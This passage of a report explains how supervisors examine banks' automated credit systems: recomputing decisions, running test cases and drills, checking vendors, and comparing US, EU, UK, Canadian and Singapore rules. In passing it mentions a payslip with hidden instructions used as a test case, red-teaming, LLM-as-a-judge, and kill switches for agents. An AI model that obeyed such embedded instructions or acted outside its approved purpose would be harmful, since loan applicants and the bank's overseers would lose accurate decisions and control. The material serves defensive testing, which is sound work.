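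Documents show what the lender planned and recorded, but they can't show that a control works. A record with no failures is a reason for suspicion. Suppose a lender reports 40 tests in a year with no failures. If each test had a 10% chance of finding a failure, the chance of 40 clean results would be only 1.5%. The controls may be unusually good, but more likely the tests were too easy or someone left out the failures.

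### Tracing and recomputing decisions

The examiners, not the lender, should choose which decisions to trace. They first have to check that the list they choose from is complete, by comparing the number of applications received through the form with the number of recorded outcomes, and the number of approved loans with the payments that left the bank. If 20,000 applications arrived and the list contains 19,900, it makes sense to start with the missing 100.

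For each chosen application, examiners trace the data from the applicant's entries to the final notice. This shows whether the records are good enough to reconstruct a decision, and it can reveal a hand-over that nobody checks. But if a fault affects 2% of approvals, a random sample of 30 has only a 45% chance of including an affected one. Examiners should also deliberately pick unusual cases, such as shared households, joint applications, overrides and decisions made during an outage. If a fault affects every shared household, one such application is enough to find it.

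Tracing 30 files gives little information about how common an error is, so the examiners next recompute many decisions. They write their own version of the affordability rule from the lender's policy and run it on the earliest recorded inputs. Software can do this for all 12,000 automatic approvals in a month. At the invented lender, where the form loses some applicants' rent, this check would find about 240 approvals that break the rule. A random sample of 300 would contain about six such approvals.

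Some of the differences may be the examiners' own mistakes, because a written policy often leaves room for interpretation. They should settle a few disputed cases with the lender before counting the rest.

Re-performing the default model is less informative. If the examiners run the lender's stored model on the recorded inputs and get the same PDs, they have shown that the lender used the model it claims to have used. They need repayment data to show whether the PDs are accurate.

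### Test cases, a drill and interviews

Examiners can add prepared test cases for situations that don't appear in past applications, such as a rent one euro over the limit, a credit bureau file with a duplicated debt or a payslip that contains hidden instructions. The lender runs the cases in its copy environment while the examiners watch, and learns the expected results only afterwards.

Results from tests on a copy of the credit-decision system count only if the copy behaves like the live system. Examiners can compare the software versions and then run 100 recent live applications through the copy. If the outcomes differ from the live system's, the examiners have to explain the differences before continuing the tests.

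A supervisor that uses the same cases at several lenders can compare the results, but the cases will eventually leak. Suppose a lender passes 39 of 40 cases that the supervisor has used elsewhere and only 12 of 20 new ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so unless the new cases are harder, the lender has probably prepared for the old ones. A supervisor should change the figures in its cases between visits and keep some cases in reserve.

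The examiners choose the component and time for the drill, and keep their own record of when each event happens. They should ask for a test in which the component keeps running but gives wrong answers. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* notes that an AI system may work normally in a technical sense while taking harmful actions. Suggested safeguards include circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it exceeds a limit, and ways to suspend an agent.

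US examiners already ask about kill switches in routine examinations, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). They can learn from the answer that a switch exists, and from a drill how long it takes to use, though staff may react faster with a supervisor in the room. In the invented lender's own drill, the last automatic approval came 4 hours 20 minutes after the alarm. If the same process takes 15 minutes when examiners are watching, the examiners should check how long it took after the real alerts of the past year.

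Examiners should interview reviewers one at a time, without their managers, and with recent files to refer to. They can ask when the reviewer last overrode the system, what happened next, and which document would have changed the decision. The OCC's framework covers much the same conditions for effective review as the earlier tests, including the authority to reject or halt an action, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Interviews are a good way to find out about this authority because people can describe pressure that no log records. They are less suited to measuring attention, since a reviewer may sincerely claim to check every tenancy agreement although the log shows that they opened 12 of the last 50. To learn how many errors reviewers catch, examiners need the results of a test with planted errors.

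### Whether findings led to changes

The last step is to check what the lender did about problems that auditors, validators and earlier examiners found. An issue marked as closed in a tracking system may not have been fixed, so the examiners should repeat the test that failed, confirm that the repair has reached the live system, and then try a variation. If the lender has corrected the rent field for shared households, for example, they might test the field for child maintenance. Wells Fargo corrected one error in its fee calculation in 2015, but related errors lasted until 2018.

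This step also shows whether the lender's validators have any influence. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by experts with the skill, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about change. An examiner can count how often the validators' objections delayed or altered a model. If the lender overruled 24 of 25 objections in three years, even excellent validation reports may have had little effect.

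Fixing known problems does not show whether a lender has others it has not found. A lender that tests very little will have few findings and may have closed all of them.

### What a vendor's model hides

When a vendor supplies the model, examiners can still carry out most steps, but they learn less from each:

| Step | What examiners can still do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Follow the data sent to the vendor and the score that comes back | How the vendor calculated the score |
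| Re-perform | Recompute the lender's own rules and any variable they can derive from raw data | Whether the score follows from the inputs |
| Test cases | Send the cases through the lender's connection, or watch the vendor run them | Whether the vendor's test installation matches its live one |
| Drill | Cut the connection, or replace the answers with false ones | How quickly the vendor would repair a real fault |
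| Earlier findings | Repeat the case that failed | What else the vendor has changed |

Examiners can check the calibration of a vendor's scores without seeing any code, because the lender has the past scores and its own repayment records. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods, but it still considers the principles of model risk management applicable, including validation and continuing analysis of outcomes.

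The vendor may itself depend on another company's language model. Greenberg Traurig warns that a bank may unknowingly rely on such a fourth party, with which it has no contract, and still be responsible for any harm to customers. Examiners can ask the lender to name every company whose software handles a credit application, ask the vendor the same question, and compare the answers. How much they learn may depend on the lender's contract with the vendor. According to the National Law Review, the OCC's framework encourages banks to consider whether they have sufficient rights to monitor, test, restrict or terminate a third party's system.

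Supervisors can sometimes examine a vendor directly. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act allows banking agencies to examine companies that perform certain services for banks. If 50 lenders use the same model, one examination of the vendor can replace 50 partial ones, although each lender's data connections, cutoffs and rules still need to be tested separately.

### When supervisors run their own tests

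By reading a bank's test report, an examiner can check whether the conclusion follows from the results. Suppose the bank's validators submitted 200 test applications and the system decided all of them correctly, but every applicant was a tenant living alone. The report would be accurate, and an examiner who only read it might find nothing to criticise, even though one application from a shared household would expose a fault in the system. A supervisor's own test adds cases that the bank did not choose, with answers it did not know in advance.

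Much supervisory work on AI so far has consisted of reviewing information that banks provide. In its workshops on credit scoring, for example, the ECB relied on what 13 banks told it.

In January 2025, the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, published findings from its examinations of lenders that used complex credit-scoring models, some with more than 1,000 input variables. At some credit card lenders, examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. They used open-source software to build alternative models, and found some that appeared to predict about as well with smaller gaps between the groups. They also found that lenders had not done enough to ensure that refusal notices gave accurate reasons, and told the lenders to test the methods that produced those reasons.

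A report written by the lender would probably not have included the alternative models, because a lender has little reason to look for evidence against its own choice. But a supervisor can compare these models only on past data, mostly from people the lender approved, so they might predict less well for new applicants. Outsiders also cannot check the results, because the CFPB did not name the lenders.

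A lender may treat a supervisory examination without findings as certification that its system is reliable, and a supervisor that has publicly cleared a system may be slow to admit that it missed something. It is safer for the supervisor to state which cases it tested and on which version of the system than to give a general verdict.

### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance is "most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The invented lender makes about 1.3 billion euros of loans a year, so it would be well below the threshold, but the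 guidance might still be relevant to it because a model helps decide every application.

The guidance excludes fixed rules, simple arithmetic, and generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. The agencies expect banks to determine the controls for anything the guidance excludes through their general risk management.

At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance for credit-scoring models, an appendix on their safety and compliance issues, and the handbook booklet on model risk that its examiners had used. The replacement covers all kinds of models in general terms, so examiners of credit models have fewer specific instructions than before.

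The guidance is also not binding. The agencies say that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they add in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An opinion article in American Banker questions whether the guidance is really non-binding, noting that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance was a rule. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test and challenge generative AI.

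An examiner's own tests are more important because the guidance is not binding. An examiner can no longer criticise a lender merely because its validation departs from the guidance, and must show that the lender broke a law or acted unsafely. A list of 240 approvals in one month that break the lender's own affordability rule is much stronger evidence of that than a missing validation report.

The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, because the policies could hinder oversight of risks from AI (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

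### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The November framework fills part of the gap, since the OCC aimed it mainly at generative and agentic systems. It has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars:

| Pillar | What the examiner considers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit |
| Control | What prevents wrong or unauthorised actions |
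| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and repair failures while essential work continues |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work |

If the invented lender were a US national bank, the April guidance would apply to its default model and the November framework to the language model that reads payslips. Neither would cover the affordability calculator. A fault in this kind of calculator caused 9,577 wrong approvals at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, but an examiner who relied on these two documents to decide where to look might never check the calculator.

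The framework goes beyond one-off testing. Steptoe report that a single validation may be insufficient for systems whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes with a new prompt, model version or vendor update. The tests Greenberg Traurig list include adversarial tests, red-teaming (in which testers act as attackers) and "LLM-as-a-judge" (in which a language model grades another system's output). Examiners should be careful with LLM-as-a-judge, because the judge may make the same mistakes as the system it grades. They can ask how often the judge agreed with people on a set of known errors.

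Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. According to Legal 500, after a failure, banks may identify everyone affected, assess each person's harm and have someone independent verify that the repair is complete.

Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that a bank may describe a system's boundaries in terms that someone can test. For example, "reads payslips, writes one monthly figure, and refers the case if two payslips differ by more than 20%" gives an examiner three things to check, whereas "assists with income verification" is too vague. The OCC adds that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. If the payslip reader started to suggest loan amounts, that would count as a failure even if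 the amounts were sensible.

The OCC's framework does not oblige banks to do anything, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026)). Crowell & Moring explain that a departure from the framework is not enough for a "matter requiring attention", the formal finding with which US supervisors require a bank to correct a weakness. Yet examiners may refer to the framework in upcoming examinations, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), and several law firms advise their clients to prepare for its themes. Banks may therefore follow it anyway, but it sets no numerical limits to tell them how much testing is enough.

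State authorities supervise many lenders that the OCC does not. Their association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published its own framework for examining AI in September 2026.

### Better Markets' criticism

Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the OCC's framework in November 2026. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) summarises the group's three objections: the framework ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible, and is inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk.

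The OCC places AI within its existing risk categories because AI can introduce or amplify risks that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance risk. It intends to update the framework regularly because the technology changes quickly, and it says examiners should use their judgement because banks differ. The OCC also believes that AI with adequate controls can widen access to financial services.

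The objection about refusals seems partly right. The tiering method considers whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a refusal notice, and the bank's legal duties remain the same. But a traceable reason can be wrong. An applicant matched to someone else's bureau file may receive a clear explanation based on that person's debts. To find such cases, an examiner has to submit test applications from creditworthy applicants and count the refusals, and nothing in the published summaries suggests that the framework calls for this.

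A governance component addresses responsibility, but Morrison Foerster summarizes it in permissive terms, saying that the board and senior management "may" set a risk appetite for AI and name accountable executives. The same summary helps explain the charge of inconsistency. The OCC tells examiners that banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI, yet suggests that boards may establish one. The statements are compatible, but they leave an examiner unsure how to judge a bank without one.

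A week earlier, Better Markets had called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every refusal that involves AI. Audits would address the weakness of self-testing more directly than any change to the framework's wording, provided the auditor chooses the cases and the lender cannot easily replace the auditor for finding problems.

### Britain and the debate on AI stress tests

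The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and sets out five principles, which cover identifying models, governance, development, independent validation and measures to reduce model risk. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, which leaves out most small lenders. These banks should consider applying the relevant parts to rule-based methods that are complex and materially affect business decisions, whereas the American guidance excludes fixed rules altogether. They also have to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

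In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the authorities' wait-and-see approach to AI exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It asked the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and the FCA to publish practical guidance for firms by the end of the year.

The best argument for supervisory tests is that a supervisor can send the same applicants through many lenders' systems. Suppose it submits 1,000 invented applicants who meet the stated policies of four lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 100. If the errors were independent, probably no applicant would be refused by all four. If 30 are, the supervisor can look for a common cause, such as a shared bureau or vendor. It can then repeat the test with a false signal of a downturn and see whether all four refuse more of the same applicants.

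Opponents can point to several practical problems. Lenders use different data, so the supervisor would need to prepare bureau files and account records in each lender's format. Capital stress tests draw on decades of recorded losses, but there is little history on which to base a realistic AI failure. If the scenario is published, lenders may prepare for that scenario alone. Existing resilience rules also already require banks to test against severe disruptions.

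These are good reasons not to set a pass mark yet, but weaker reasons not to run the test, because the number of applicants whom all four lenders refuse is useful even without a pass mark. Resilience tests don't replace this test because each firm runs them separately.

The FCA also offers live testing, in which firms try AI systems in real markets with the regulator's support. The regulator can observe how real customers react, which no copy of the live environment can reproduce. But firms volunteer for live testing, and those with the weakest controls have the least reason to do so. Live testing therefore helps the regulator and firms learn, but it can't replace examinations.

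### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act makes some of these tests a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring but not fraud detection. Three articles matter most to a tester:

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy, resist errors, faults and manipulation, and declare the accuracy in the instructions |
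| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, ensure that the input data it controls are relevant, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend use if it poses a risk |

Under the EU AI Act, the provider develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer. When a lender buys a model, an examiner may find that the vendor tested it on clean data, while the faults arise in the lender's data feeds, which fall under the deployer's duties in Article 26.

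The Act requires thresholds but gives no figures for them. Providers of credit-scoring systems also assess their own compliance, without an outside body. The authority that supervises a bank will normally also enforce the Act at that bank, and can demand documentation and data. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code and other tests have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. A supervisor that wants to see the code should therefore first submit test cases and record what they failed to resolve.

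Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires lenders to keep logs for at least six months, though financial rules may require longer. A lender that kept them for only six months could not reconstruct a credit decision once its twelve-month default outcome was known.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Systems in use before then will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. This could give lenders a reason to keep an old model and its weaknesses, or to describe large changes as small ones. An examiner can test a claim that a change was small by running the old and new versions on the same applications and counting how many outcomes differ.

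Lenders still have rules to follow during the delay. In its 2020 guidelines on loan origination, the European Banking Authority already expects banks to understand their automated credit models and to keep them traceable, auditable and robust. In November 2025, the authority reported finding no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking law. Lenders can therefore reuse much of their existing evidence, but any gaps in it will remain. For example, the tests may cover the model but not the calculator used alongside it.

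### Canada and Singapore

Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, differs from the American guidance mainly in scope. It applies to every federally regulated financial institution, whatever its size, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions can adapt their effort to the risk, but they must first identify their models and rate the risk of each. An examiner can therefore ask even a small bank for a list of its models and its reason for deciding that little effort is enough.

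In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and agents as well as older techniques. They would apply to all financial institutions in proportion to their use of AI. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Reliance suits credit decisions well as a factor, because a simple model that the institution could not replace for a week may deserve more testing than a complex one with a working fallback.

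### Fixed tests or principles

Most of these authorities set principles and let each lender choose its own tests. They could instead prescribe the tests, for example by requiring every lender to inject ten named faults each year and catch at least nine. Results would then be easier to compare, and applicants would have the same minimum protection at every lender. Examiners would also not have to debate with lenders whether a test was severe enough.

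A fixed limit in a rule can stay wrong for years. If a rule had made the customary population stability index (PSI) limit of 0.10 compulsory, a lender with 20,000 applicants a month could have missed a harmful shift and still passed. Lenders would also concentrate on the ten named faults. Principles avoid both problems but let a reluctant lender choose easy tests, especially if supervisors can't criticise the lender for departing from the guidance.

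Small lenders object to these tests mainly because of the cost. Suppose a full set of tests costs 250,000 euros a year. The hypothetical lender, which makes 162,000 loans a year, would pay about 1.50 euros per loan. A lender that makes 200 loans a month would pay 104 euros per loan, or 1.3% of an average loan of 8,000 euros. The smaller lender might stop lending, or buy a vendor's product and do no testing.

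A small lender that approves 200 loans a month can recompute all the approvals, so it needs no statistical bound. But it can hardly test calibration, because a full year of lending produces only 96 expected defaults at a 4% default rate. If the rate rose to 5%, the expected number would be 120, a difference of 2.5 standard deviations, and the lender would have to wait another year for the last loans to reach twelve months before it could see the full increase.

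A reasonable compromise is for supervisors to prescribe a few tests whose correct results follow from the lender's own policy. Every lender could recompute its affordability decisions, run a short set of cases just inside and outside its limits, and time one emergency stop a year. If this costs a small lender 15,000 euros, that is about six euros per loan. For harder questions, such as how much drift to tolerate, supervisors could set principles and have the lender write down its limits and reasons before it tests.

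When many small lenders buy the same model from one vendor, the supervisor could watch the vendor run a common set of tests and share the results with all of them. Each lender would still have to send a few test cases through its own connection to the model, because even a sound model can't prevent errors in the lender's own systems, such as an application form that fails to pass on the applicant's rent.
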